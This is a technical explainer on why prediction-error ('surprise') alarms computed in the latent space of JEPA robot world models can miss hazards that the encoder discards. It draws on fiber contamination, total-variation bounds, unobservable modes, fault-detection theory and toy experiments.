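# Prediction error in latent space when encoders discard safety-relevant detail

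## What is prediction error in latent space, and why treat it as a warning?

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict an agent's next observation from its past observations and its actions. Robots use such models to simulate actions before taking them. They can also compare each prediction with what they then observe. A large mismatch suggests that something has happened which the training data did not cover, such as a dropped part or a blocked corridor. Engineers measure this mismatch as a number and call it "surprise."

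Some world models make this comparison on images, while others make it on a compressed code of the image. In the latter, a network called the encoder turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a list of numbers far shorter than the list of its pixel values. This shorter list is called the latent, latent state, or embedding. A second network, the predictor, forecasts the next latent from the current one and, in models for control, the agent's action. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns this way, by predicting the latent of a missing or future observation without ever reconstructing the pixels.

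### One prediction, step by step

Suppose a wheeled robot is crossing a warehouse. Its camera delivers a frame, and the encoder f turns that frame, often together with a few earlier ones, into a latent. The controller has picked an action, say "roll forward half a metre". From the latent and the action the predictor p computes a forecast, the latent that the next frame ought to have. The robot moves, the camera delivers the next frame, and the same encoder turns this one into a latent too. There are now two lists of equal length, one forecast and one observed. The distance d between them is the latent surprise:

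S = d( p( f(context), action ), f(next) )

A common choice for d is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. For example, if the forecast is (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the observed latent is (0.2, 0.4, −0.5), only the second entries differ, by 0.6, so S is 0.36. S would be zero if the lists were identical, even if the two camera frames looked different. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) computed a distance between forecast and observed latents at each step of a video, which let them match changes in surprise to events on screen.

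The encoder appears on both sides of the comparison. Pixels enter the formula only as its input.

### LeWorldModel as a concrete case

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small JEPA with about 15 million parameters that trains on a single graphics card in a few hours. It learns from recordings of simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into a target position. The recordings contain frames and actions but no rewards or other annotations.

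The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes relations among them. Each frame has 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), and its latent has 192, or one for every 784 in the frame. The predictor is a second transformer, about twice the encoder's size, that takes the actions and the latents of up to three frames and outputs the next latent.

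Training minimizes the sum of two terms. The first is the prediction loss,

L_pred = ‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is the forecast and z is the latent of the frame that actually followed. This is the same quantity as latent surprise. Training pushes it down on ordinary recordings, so that a high value later on stands out.

When prediction loss is the only training objective, a model can reduce it to zero with latents that carry no information about the world. This happens if the encoder maps every frame to the same latent c and the predictor always outputs c. A robot using this model would measure zero prediction error even while rolling off a loading dock. This failure is called complete collapse, and it is the most extreme of several ways in which latents can lose information.

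The second term exists to rule it out. SIGReg, short for Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer, pushes the latents towards a round Gaussian cloud, with equal spread in all 192 directions. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the latents onto 1,024 random lines and measures, on each line, how far the projected points depart from a standard bell curve. A theorem of Cramér and Wold justifies the shortcut, since a distribution that matches along every line also matches as a whole. A constant latent projects to a single spike on each line and incurs a heavy penalty. The full loss is

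L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where Z is the collection of latents and λ, the weight of the second term, is 0.1 by default.

SIGReg controls how the latents are distributed, but it does not specify which facts about the scene the 192 numbers should encode. Maes and colleagues tested which facts could be recovered using linear probes, which are simple models trained on frozen latents. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the probe's estimates of the position of the arm's tip had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. For the tip's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis, the correlation was only 0.12, and a more flexible nonlinear probe reached 0.21. A hazard caused by the gripper pointing the wrong way would therefore be unlikely to show up in such a latent.

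A competing model in the same comparison reached 0.83 on yaw with a linear probe. Its encoder was pretrained separately on roughly 124 million images, and its designers froze it while they trained the predictor. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both designs as common among JEPA world models. Freezing the encoder prevents collapse during the predictor's training because the latents can no longer change, but it also makes the score depend on what the earlier training happened to keep.

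### The case for ignoring what nobody can predict

JEPA world models, as Terver and colleagues define them, learn their dynamics only from the prediction loss in latent space. Dreamer, a well-known series of world models for reinforcement learning, also predicts in a latent space, but it isn't a JEPA because its training includes reconstructing images from latents and predicting rewards. A reconstruction loss penalizes an encoder for dropping visible detail, roughly in proportion to how much of the image that detail accounts for, while a latent prediction loss has no such penalty.

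Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA in 2022, regarded the encoder's ability to leave out unpredictable detail as the architecture's main advantage. Nobody can forecast every pixel of a future video. Leaves move in the wind and ponds ripple, and a model that must predict them uses enormous resources and still gets them wrong. If the encoder instead gives the same latent to all frames that differ only in how the leaves hang, a single forecast is correct for all of them. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork in the road, the latent may hold the car's position, orientation and speed and leave out the trees along the road. But he wanted training to keep each latent as informative about its observation as it can be while still being predictable. Designers can also add outputs that learn to predict quantities known to matter for the task.

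Concern about unpredictable detail, such as moving leaves, predates the JEPA. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents to explore video games by rewarding them for prediction error. An agent rewarded for error in pixels could watch a tree's leaves or television static forever, since neither becomes predictable. Pathak and colleagues argued that good features should capture what the agent controls and what it cannot control but can be affected by, such as a car with another driver. Nothing else should influence the features. Most hazards a warning system is meant to detect are like that car, outside the agent's control but able to affect it. However, their encoder learned its features by inferring which action the agent had taken between two frames, and a car approaching from the side may not help with that inference.

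Unpredictable detail can make an alarm both raise false alarms and miss hazards. For example, suppose moving leaves and camera flicker make a pixel-based score vary between 40 and 60 on an ordinary day, and a real hazard adds 5. A threshold below 60 will cause false alarms, while one above 60 will miss most hazards. If removing the leaves and flicker keeps the ordinary score between 0 and 1, an increase of 5 is easy to detect.

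*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) supports this with a simulation of a small "noisy TV" system with strong irrelevant signals. Models that predicted latents filtered out those signals, while models that reconstructed the observations did not. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear models that latent prediction is preferable when the irrelevant features are strong, and that reconstruction is preferable when they are weak. The proof takes as given which features are irrelevant, but in a warehouse someone has to decide that, or training will determine it by default.

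### From a score to a warning

To use the score as a warning, engineers set a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. They usually record normal operation, compute the scores and place the threshold near the top of their range. If 95 percent of normal runs stay below the threshold, about one normal run in twenty will cause a false alarm. The system misses any hazard whose score stays below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed hazards.

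Raising the threshold for prediction error can sharply reduce the number of anomalies a detector catches. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for the four-legged Spot robot, which reads gauges at industrial sites. They trained one world model on good views of gauges and another on known kinds of bad view, and counted a video as an anomaly only if the prediction errors of both models crossed their thresholds. The anomalies included glare, shadow and blur. The detector caught 48 of 53 anomalies with the thresholds at the 90 percent level of the calibration videos, and 41 at the 95 percent level. At 100 percent, where each threshold equals the highest score in its calibration set, it caught none. Reconstruction error, which compares images instead of latents, caught only 26 at the 90 percent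 level.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre, where the usual failure is a dropped cable. They trained a world model only on successful runs and set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that caps the false alarm rate, here at 15 percent, if future normal runs resemble the calibration runs. Latent prediction error correctly classified 88.3 percent of normal runs and 87.5 percent of failed runs, on a test set of only seven normal and nine failed runs. The model's estimate of its own uncertainty correctly classified more of the failed runs, 95.1 percent, perhaps because a prediction can be accurate by luck.

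These results are encouraging, but both robots used the Cosmos Tokenizer, which NVIDIA trained to reconstruct images. That training rewards an encoder for keeping visible detail, an incentive that JEPA training lacks. Ward and colleagues caution that hardware wear, sensor drift or a changed environment can invalidate the statistical cap, and that something as harmless as a new background colour may set off the alarm. Even when the cap holds, it limits only false alarms. The rate of missed hazards depends on how far a hazard moves the score, which cannot be learned from a recording of normal operation because it contains no hazards.

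More refined scores also rely on normal operation to set the threshold. For example, the detector in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) divides each prediction error by the uncertainty the model predicted for it, so errors count for less where the model predicted high uncertainty. It averages over several time steps and expresses the result as the number of standard deviations from normal operation.

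Slowing down after an alarm makes sense because a slower robot does less damage in a collision and has more time to gather observations. The same response also applies outside latent space. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a robot's estimate of collision risk rises with the uncertainty of its collision model, and its objective then favours low speed. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) reports that simulated drivers went more slowly in unfamiliar settings and that agents in another task learned to ask for help. The inspection robot of Ho and colleagues zooms in on a blurry gauge and checks it again. An unnecessary pause usually does little harm, so engineers may accept a fair number of false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but this works only if the hazard raises the score that triggers the alarm.

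### Invariance, harmless and dangerous

An encoder is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same or nearly the same. Invariance is useful in LeCun's example of roadside trees, and many training methods produce it by altering an image and penalizing any difference between the latents of the original and altered versions. Lighting is the standard example. Van Assel and colleagues point out that recognizing or counting objects does not depend on small shifts in colour or brightness, so a latent that leaves them out works better for these tasks. When a cloud passes over the warehouse skylight, every pixel in the frame darkens, but the latent hardly changes and S stays low. Without this invariance, the change in light might raise S enough to stop the robot.

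Suppose a forklift leaks oil, and a thin film spreads across the robot's path. On camera, the film is a faint sheen that differs little in pixel values from a reflection of the ceiling lamps. An encoder that has become invariant to such reflections may give the oily floor the same latent as a dry one. The predictor forecasts a dry floor, the observed latent matches the forecast, and S is as low as it would be on a dry floor. Adjusting the threshold cannot help, because a threshold low enough to flag the oil would also flag the dry floor.

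Recent work on safety treats this as a general problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, lists the loss of safety-relevant information through compression among the risks of world models, and notes that earning reward and staying safe can place different requirements on a latent. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a safety check computed on latents can return "safe" when the physical state is unsafe, because the encoder has merged distinct physical states into one latent. Latent surprise can fail in the same way because it depends only on what the encoder keeps. It therefore makes sense to check whether a hazard affects the score at all before choosing a threshold or response.

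## Can a hazard the encoder ignores ever register as prediction error?

The problem of the oily floor does not depend on how good the predictor is. Let o be a frame of the dry floor and o′ a frame of the oily one, and suppose the robot arrives at either with the same earlier latents and the same actions. If f(o) = f(o′), then

S(o) = d( p(past), f(o) ) = d( p(past), f(o′) ) = S(o′)

The equality holds for every distance d and every predictor p. A more accurate predictor changes both scores by the same amount.

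### Fibers and contaminated fibers

The fiber of a latent is the set of world states that the encoder maps to it. A large fiber can be harmless, for example when its states differ only in how some leaves hang. A fiber becomes a problem when it contains both safe and dangerous states.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) formalizes this with a definition and a proof. The sensors g turn a world state x into an observation, and the encoder E turns the observation into a latent, Φ(x) = E(g(x)). An action u is a hazard in state x if taking it leaves the robot unable to recover, for instance by braking; otherwise it is safe. A fiber, the set of states that share a latent, is contaminated for u if u is a hazard in one of its states and safe in another. For example, a dry floor and an oily floor may share a fiber that is contaminated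 for "roll forward at full speed" but not for "stand still".

The proposition from Mootz and colleagues covers any function r that takes a latent and an action and returns a verdict. Since r depends on the state x only through Φ(x), if Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u) for every action u. On a fiber contaminated for u, r therefore gives the same verdict for two states with opposite labels and is wrong about at least one of them. Mootz and colleagues apply the result to learned safety values, barrier functions and monitors of model error, a family that includes latent surprise.

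Latent surprise depends on a sequence of latents, because it compares the latest latent with a forecast made from earlier ones. A corollary in *Latent Safety Filters* states that if two trajectories have produced the same latents and actions so far, no calculation on that record can tell them apart. A longer memory therefore helps a monitor only if the trajectories' latents differed at some point in the record.

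Contamination is a yes-or-no property, and a fiber with one slightly worse state counts the same as a fiber with a fatal one. The fiber defect, which *Latent Safety Filters* introduces, measures how much worse things can be. It needs a safety function h(x), such as the robot's distance in metres from the edge of a loading dock, and a reference state x_z on the fiber of each latent z:

D(z) = sup [ h(x_z) − h(x) ], taken over all states x on the fiber that the robot can reach

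If the reference state is 1.5 m from the edge and another reachable state with the same latent is 0.2 m from the edge, the defect is 1.3 m. Any safety margin engineers establish for the reference state can be up to 1.3 m smaller for the robot's true state.

An experiment in the same paper compares the defect with ordinary prediction error. The task is to balance a pole on a cart, and h is 1 at the middle of the track and 0 at either end. Among 29 encoders that learned only to predict and to imitate a controller, the median estimated defect was 0.80, most of the way from the middle of the track to its end. Among 30 encoders with an extra loss term that keeps the cart's position recoverable, the median was 0.03. Yet prediction error averaged 0.96 for the first group and 1.29 for the second, so an engineer choosing the group with the lower average error would have chosen the encoders with the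 larger defects. The experiment is limited in that the encoders compressed four true physical quantities into two numbers, which is much simpler than compressing images, and the defects are estimates from samples.

### What the camera missed and what the encoder dropped

Two states that produce identical observations always have identical latents, since the encoder receives only the observation. Mootz and colleagues include this in their proposition to distinguish two reasons a hazard may cause no prediction error: either the sensor misses it or the encoder discards it. Under dim lamps, a clear film of oil may leave every pixel value unchanged. The robot then needs another sensor, such as one that measures wheel slip, because no encoder can detect the film from those pixels. Under brighter lamps, the film may show as a faint sheen that the camera records but the encoder drops. A different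 encoder could keep the sheen from the same frames. In a maze test by the same researchers, the encoder was at fault, because the image showed a block in the way but the world model's latent did not hold it.

Engineers can check whether the encoder discards a hazard if they can stage it. For example, they can photograph the same stretch of floor dry and oily from the same spot. If the frames differ by more than camera noise but the latents do not, the encoder discarded the oil. Engineers can't run this check for hazards that nobody has thought to stage.

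### When the latents are nearly equal

Real encoders seldom give two different frames exactly the same latent, so a graded version of the argument matters more in practice. Let P₀ be the distribution of latents in normal operation and P₁ their distribution when the hazard is present. The total variation distance TV(P₁, P₀) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, use it to bound any detector that reads only such a representation:

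hit rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀)

The bound follows from the definition of the distance, because "the alarm sounds" is an event, and no event's probabilities under the two distributions can differ by more than the distance. With a distance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector catches at most 6 percent of hazards. The inequality is standard in statistics. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses it to bound how well software can spot machine-written essays, and states it in a form that also covers detectors with a graded output.

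The ceiling on the detection rate is often loose. Suppose a score follows a bell curve in normal operation, and a hazard shifts the curve upwards by an eighth of its standard deviation. The total variation distance between the two curves is about 0.05. With the threshold set for 1 percent false alarms, the detector catches 1.4 percent of hazards, well below the ceiling of 6 percent.

Encoding can shrink the distance between two distributions but never increase it. If the distributions of frames with and without oil are 0.9 apart and the distributions of their latents are only 0.05 apart, the encoder has discarded most of the difference, and no statistic computed from the latents can recover it.

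Repeated observation helps somewhat. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025), in a proof about finding hidden patterns in networks, recalls that the total distance for several independent observations is at most the sum of their individual distances. Ten independent frames at 0.05 each could therefore reach a total of at most 0.5. In the bell-curve example, averaging the score over 100 independent frames raises the hit rate from 1.4 to 14 percent, and averaging over 1,000 raises it to about 95 percent. But successive video frames share their lighting and viewpoint, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent frames. If the distance is exactly zero, it stays zero however many frames the robot collects.

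Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, arrive at a similar limit through information theory. They suppose that an input consists of two independent parts, and that the training task needs only one of them. The most compressed representation that still solves the task then contains no information about the other part, and every detector built on it fails for labels that depend on that part. Choosing different training examples as "normal" does not help. For cases in which a little information leaks through, they turn to Fano's inequality. When a hazard is present half the time, it reduces to

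H(e) ≥ 1 − I

where e is the error rate of the best possible classifier, I is the information in bits that the latent carries about the hazard, and H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. A latent with 0.1 bit about the hazard leaves an error rate of at least 32 percent, when guessing would give 50. The theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes complete compression, which real training only approaches, so the leaky case is the realistic one.

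Experiments by Cao and colleagues illustrate the point outside world models. The researchers had AI agents write programs that play the arcade game Seaquest, together with runtime checks meant to flag broken assumptions, and then changed the rules of the game. The checks missed 52 percent of the resulting failures, and no threshold on how often a check was contradicted produced a usable alarm. The researchers then added checks on further relations among the recorded variables, without changing the programs. Misses fell to about 4 percent when the added relations were connected to the failures, but stayed at 50 percent when they were not.

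### Late registration through consequences

A hazard the encoder ignores can still change something the encoder keeps. Suppose a robot's latent holds its position, and the prediction error is the distance between the robot's predicted and actual positions. The error is usually 0.02 m per step, and the alarm threshold is 0.06 m. A film of oil lies across the robot's path, but the encoder ignores it.

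| Step | What happens | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The oil comes into view | 0.02 m | Silent |
| 2 | The wheels roll onto it at a steady speed | 0.02 m | Silent |
| 3 | The robot brakes and slips | 0.20 m | Sounds |

The oil triggers the alarm only by causing the 0.20 m slip. A thinner film might add only 0.03 m of slip to each step. The error would then be 0.05 m at most, and the alarm would not go off. The predictor starts from the latest latent at every step, so small errors do not add up in the score. Ten such steps could still leave the robot 0.30 m from where its original plan had put it.

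A late alarm is useful only if the robot can respond after the first changed latent and before the harm becomes irreversible. On an open floor, a slip of 0.20 m does no harm, and the robot can cross the rest of the oil slowly. Slower processes leave even more time. If a gripper loses its hold by a millimetre a minute, an alarm after five minutes may still save the part. But if the robot brakes 0.15 m from the edge of a loading dock, the same 0.20 m slip takes it over the edge, and the alarm sounds during the fall. If the encoder has discarded the edge itself, the latent may not depart from the forecast until the robot is already tipping. *Latent Safety Filters* credits Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy with the term "prediction gaps" for failures that are visible once they occur but that nobody could have anticipated from the latent.

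Unstable systems leave a monitor especially little time, because small deviations grow exponentially. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, simulated a flexible arm with 20 sections that must balance upright. They trained one model with only latent prediction and the regularizer SIGReg, and its latent dynamics lacked the single bending motion through which the arm loses balance. Under a controller based on that model, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. At the simulation's 0.05 seconds per step, a monitor would have had about nine readings before impact. Lutkus and colleagues tested control, not alarms, so we can't tell from their experiment at which reading a surprise score would have risen.

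The strength of the link between the hazard and the retained features also matters. *Latent Safety Filters* works this out for a system with two quantities, of which the encoder keeps only x₁:

rate of change of x₁ = u + c·x₂

Here u is the known control input, x₂ is the dropped quantity, and c is the strength of its influence. Subtracting u from the observed rate of change and dividing by c gives x₂. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate of x₂, so when c is small, a good estimate requires very low-noise measurements or a long observation time. With c = 0, x₂ has no effect on the observations.

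### Hazards that never register

The same paper gives an example in which the details the encoder drops have no effect on the ones it keeps. An encoder for the balancing cart keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change, and drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is. Two simulated runs therefore had identical latents and prediction errors throughout, even though their carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0.

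A robot that damages itself will usually disturb some feature its encoder retains sooner or later, but harm to others may never do so. For example, if a robot leaks coolant onto the goods behind it and its encoder discards the puddle, the robot can keep moving exactly as predicted, and the leak then produces no prediction error.

In control theory, the unobservable subspace of a linear system contains every difference between two states that never affects the measured output. The system is detectable if these differences all decay to zero on their own. In *Latent Safety Filters*, quantities the encoder drops require a finite safety margin if they decay. If they grow, and safety worsens without limit as they do, no safety guarantee can be computed from the latent state.

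Standard JEPA training does not rule out an encoder that ignores growing hazards. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that prediction loss and SIGReg can both reach their minimum with an encoder that drops every unstable direction, even when the observations contain all of them. For example, suppose one quantity halves at every step and another doubles, and the encoder keeps only the one that halves. The rule "multiply by one half" then predicts every latent perfectly. If the doubling quantity starts at 0.01, it reaches 10.24 after ten steps, while the surprise score stays at zero. The retained quantity can follow a Gaussian distribution by itself, so SIGReg adds no penalty. Toso and colleagues also prove that no controller restricted to such latents can stabilize the system. They show that these minima exist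 but do not establish how often training ends in one.

### The comparison with fault detection

Engineers have long monitored aircraft and industrial plants with residuals, signals that should stay near zero while everything works and move away from zero after a fault. Latent surprise is a learned residual. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, gives the exact condition under which a linear residual can reveal a fault. The outputs of the plant depend on known controls, on unknown disturbances such as wind, and on faults. A useful residual must respond to the fault and to none of the disturbances. In a system without noise, such a residual exists if and only if

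rank [ G_d G_f ] > rank G_d

where the matrix G_d describes how disturbances reach the outputs and G_f how the fault does. In words, the fault must affect the outputs in some way that no combination of disturbances could imitate.

Suppose a single light sensor measures d + f, where d is the brightness of a lamp's reflection and f is the brightness of an oily sheen. The matrices that map d and f to the reading each have the single entry 1, so their combined rank is also 1, and any filter that cancels the reflection also cancels the sheen. If a second sensor measures d alone, the combined rank rises to 2, and subtracting its reading from the first isolates f. An encoder that is invariant to reflections has the same limitation as the single sensor whenever the oil looks like a reflection. The second sensor supplies new evidence that a cleverer calculation on the first reading would not replace.

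Varga also distinguishes between faults that keep the residual nonzero and faults that disturb it only briefly, so that the signal fades while the fault persists. Surprise scores are prone to this fading. When a robot drops a part, the score may jump. A few frames later, the predictor's context includes the part on the floor, so its predictions are accurate again and the score returns to normal, even though the part still blocks the aisle. An operator who looks only at the current score would miss the part.

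Some faults can even grow without ever changing the residual. *Data-Driven Robust Receding Horizon Fault Estimation* (2015) derives them from a system's zeros, the rates of growth or decay at which internal effects cancel an input before it reaches the output. If a residual equals the current fault minus twice the previous one, a fault that runs 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 gives zero every time. This is a special case because the cancellation requires a matching initial state, but it shows that even a large fault can go undetected. Engineers call the motion that continues inside a system while its output stays at zero "zero dynamics".

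Classical engineers usually know the matrices and the list of possible faults, so they can run the rank test at the design stage and add a sensor where the test fails. Users of world models can't do this for a neural encoder in an open warehouse, because neither the matrices nor the list exists.

### Ensembles and distances computed on latents

Measuring disagreement among predictors does not solve the problem either. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several predictors from different starting weights to forecast the next latent. Where the predictors disagree, the training data probably did not cover the transition. Seo and colleagues prefer this measure to scoring the predicted latent alone, because a world model often turns an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking forecast. Disagreement can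 flag an unusual combination of latent and action that the other score would miss. But it depends only on the latent and the action, so it takes the same value for every state on a fiber. On the oily floor, all the predictors receive the latent of a dry floor, so they agree as much as they would on a dry one.

If each member of an ensemble has its own encoder, a hazard stays hidden from the ensemble only if every encoder drops it. The joint fibers, which are the sets of inputs that none of the encoders can tell apart, can therefore be smaller, depending on how differently the encoders learned. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) notes that nothing prevents all members of an ensemble from making the same mistake. Sharing a training objective can also lead the encoders to drop the same feature.

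Measuring distance to the training data in latent space also misses a hazard that the encoder ignores. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how such measures fail through feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones. If the encoder ignores oil on a floor, the latent of the oily floor lies among thousands of latents of dry floors, so its distance to the nearest one is small.

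The usual remedy for feature collapse changes the network itself. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) sets out a lower bound on how close two latents may lie:

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≥ L · d(x₁, x₂)

Here h is the network, d is a distance between inputs, and L is a positive constant. Under this bound, two different inputs can never share a latent, which removes contaminated fibers for anything the camera records. But the encoder also stops being invariant to irrelevant changes. If L is 0.1, leaves that change the image by 50 units must move the latent by at least 5, while for a sheen that changes it by 2 units, the guaranteed movement is only 0.2. The latent then contains the nuisance variation that latent prediction was supposed to remove, and this variation can still hide the faint hazard. A continuous network also cannot give every possible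 image a different latent while reducing 150,528 values to 192. The bound can therefore hold only on a smaller set, such as images that resemble the training data, and a new hazard may fall outside that set.

A signal can respond to a hazard the encoder ignores only if it uses something besides latents and actions. Comparisons with the raw image do, and so does JEPA-SCORE, which Balestriero and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) explains that the score is computed from the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each entry of the latent responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Two frames with the same latent can have different Jacobians, and so different scores. Inputs from densely populated regions of the training data tend to score higher, so a low score may indicate novelty, but an oily floor will not necessarily score low. The score also takes a lot of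 computation, because the Jacobian of an encoder with 192 outputs and 150,528 inputs has nearly 29 million entries, and a robot would need a new one for every frame.

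## Why does training to predict discard details that matter for safety?

Training on prediction error favors encoders that drop unpredictable details, because the predictor must forecast every feature in the latent. Suppose a lamp in the warehouse is on or off at random in each frame, and one entry of the latent records it as +1 or −1. The best forecast for this entry is the average, 0, so its squared error is 1 in every frame. If the encoder leaves the lamp out, that error disappears. The loss is the same whether the lamp is decorative or warns that a crane is about to swing across the aisle.

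SIGReg complicates this slightly. It requires every direction of the latent to have variance 1, so the encoder must replace the lamp with something else. If a quantity has variance 1 and a correlation of ρ with its own previous value, the best linear forecast from that value has an average squared error of 1 − ρ². Some invented values show which replacements reduce the loss most:

| Feature | Correlation with its previous value | Prediction error |
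|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the wall | 1.00 | 0 |
| Slow pallet truck | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Person walking about | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Random lamp | 0 | 1 |

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVL-JEPA*, give a general formula for what a feature u contributes. Let Y be the future latent and X everything else the predictor receives. Keeping u reduces the expected squared error by

gain(u) = E[ tr Var( E[Y | X, u] | X ) ]

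The gain is how much the best forecast still varies with u once X is known. It is zero for the lamp if nothing else in the latent depends on the lamp.

Neither SIGReg nor VICReg, a regularizer that keeps the entries of the latent varied and uncorrelated, corrects this. Qiao and colleagues point out that varied images can produce a healthy distribution of latents even if the latents carry no information about how the scene changes. They also note that the loss doesn't push the encoder to separate two states that lead to the same future latents under the actions in the training data. For example, if a robot always rolled slowly and steadily in its recordings, it moved the same way on dry and oily floors, and the difference would have appeared only under hard braking.

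### A feature that decides the reward and still disappears

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this mechanism on artificial 12-by-12-pixel greyscale images. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner shows a single bit, and the background pattern shifts in a fully predictable way. The experiment independently varies whether the bit is controllable, meaning that the agent's action sets its next value, and whether it is relevant, meaning that it determines which action earns a reward. The critical case is a bit that is relevant but exogenous, which means it changes regardless of what the agent does, like a traffic light.

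Another setting controls how predictable the exogenous bit is by fixing the probability that it keeps its value in the next frame, from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1.0 (no change). The bit determines the reward at every setting, so if an encoder keeps the bit at 1.0 and loses it at 0.5, the loss can't be because the bit is irrelevant to the task. Pendharkar checked this in a second environment with larger images. A linear probe read the bit from JEPA latents with an accuracy of 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when it was a coin flip. With a reconstruction loss, accuracy was 1.00 in both cases.

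The main experiment used the coin flip and compared six training objectives using the same encoder architecture. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the exogenous, relevant bit when the recorded actions were random. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Objective | Signal used in training | 12 × 12 images | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | Next latent | 0.51 | 0.51 |
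| Action-conditioned JEPA | Next latent, with the action as input | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | Next latent, and inferring the action | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics | Inferring the action | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Reward-grounded JEPA | Next latent and reward labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two results near 0.60 varied widely between runs. Pendharkar attributes this to random actions that happened to carry some information about the bit.

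The latents had not collapsed. On the 12 by 12 images, the effective rank of the latents that lost the bit, roughly the number of directions in use, was 38 to 42. This is selective omission, the loss of one feature from an otherwise varied latent. Enlarging the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56.

Pendharkar did not compute a surprise score, but one measurement indicates how well such a score could detect the bit. In a single run, the average latents for the two values of the bit were 0.105 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.998 under reconstruction. If the latents for each value follow a bell curve, the 0.105 gap corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.04. A detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate could then catch a change in the bit at most about 5 percent of the time.

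Reward grounding was the only objective that selected features by relevance. It kept the relevant bit whether or not the agent could control it and dropped the irrelevant ones, while reconstruction kept them all. It also needed few labels. Accuracy reached 0.72 with rewards on 1 percent of the recorded transitions, 0.77 with 2 percent and 1.00 with 5 percent. Pendharkar counts a feature as retained at 0.75 or above, so labeling 2 percent, or 400 of the 20,000 transitions, was enough. But the bit determined the reward in all 400. If oil appeared in one transition in a thousand, 400 randomly chosen labels would probably not include any with oil.

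Pendharkar acknowledges that the study is narrow. It uses toy environments, averages each result over at most three random seeds, and does not test any large pretrained models. It shows that the failure exists but does not estimate how often it occurs in natural data.

Predictability alone was not enough to keep a feature. Action-conditioned JEPA lost the controllable bits too, with an accuracy of 0.51, even though its predictor received the action that set their next value. The background may have offered an easier way to reduce the loss.

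### When an unpredictable feature is worth keeping

A traffic light may help predict the traffic even if the light itself can't be predicted. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) therefore argues that the loss selects sets of features rather than individual features. The paper proves that, among sets that fill the latent as the regularizer requires, an ideally trained encoder keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values.

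For example, suppose a light turns red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides in the next step only if the light is green now.

| Features kept | Size | Information about their own next values |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Cyclist | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Light and cyclist | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two fixed background details | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Neither the light nor the cyclist can be predicted from its own past, but together they provide one bit of information about their future. The encoder can therefore keep the light in the latent, unless it uses that space for a fixed background of the same size.

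Levy and colleagues tested this with a collage of two photographs and a two-valued light. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two, and with probability q the light determined which one. The light's next value was always random. As q increased, probes read the light from the latent more accurately. The latents had only three numbers, so encoding one feature left less room for the others. This account also explains Pendharkar's result, since the corner patch did not help predict anything else in the image.

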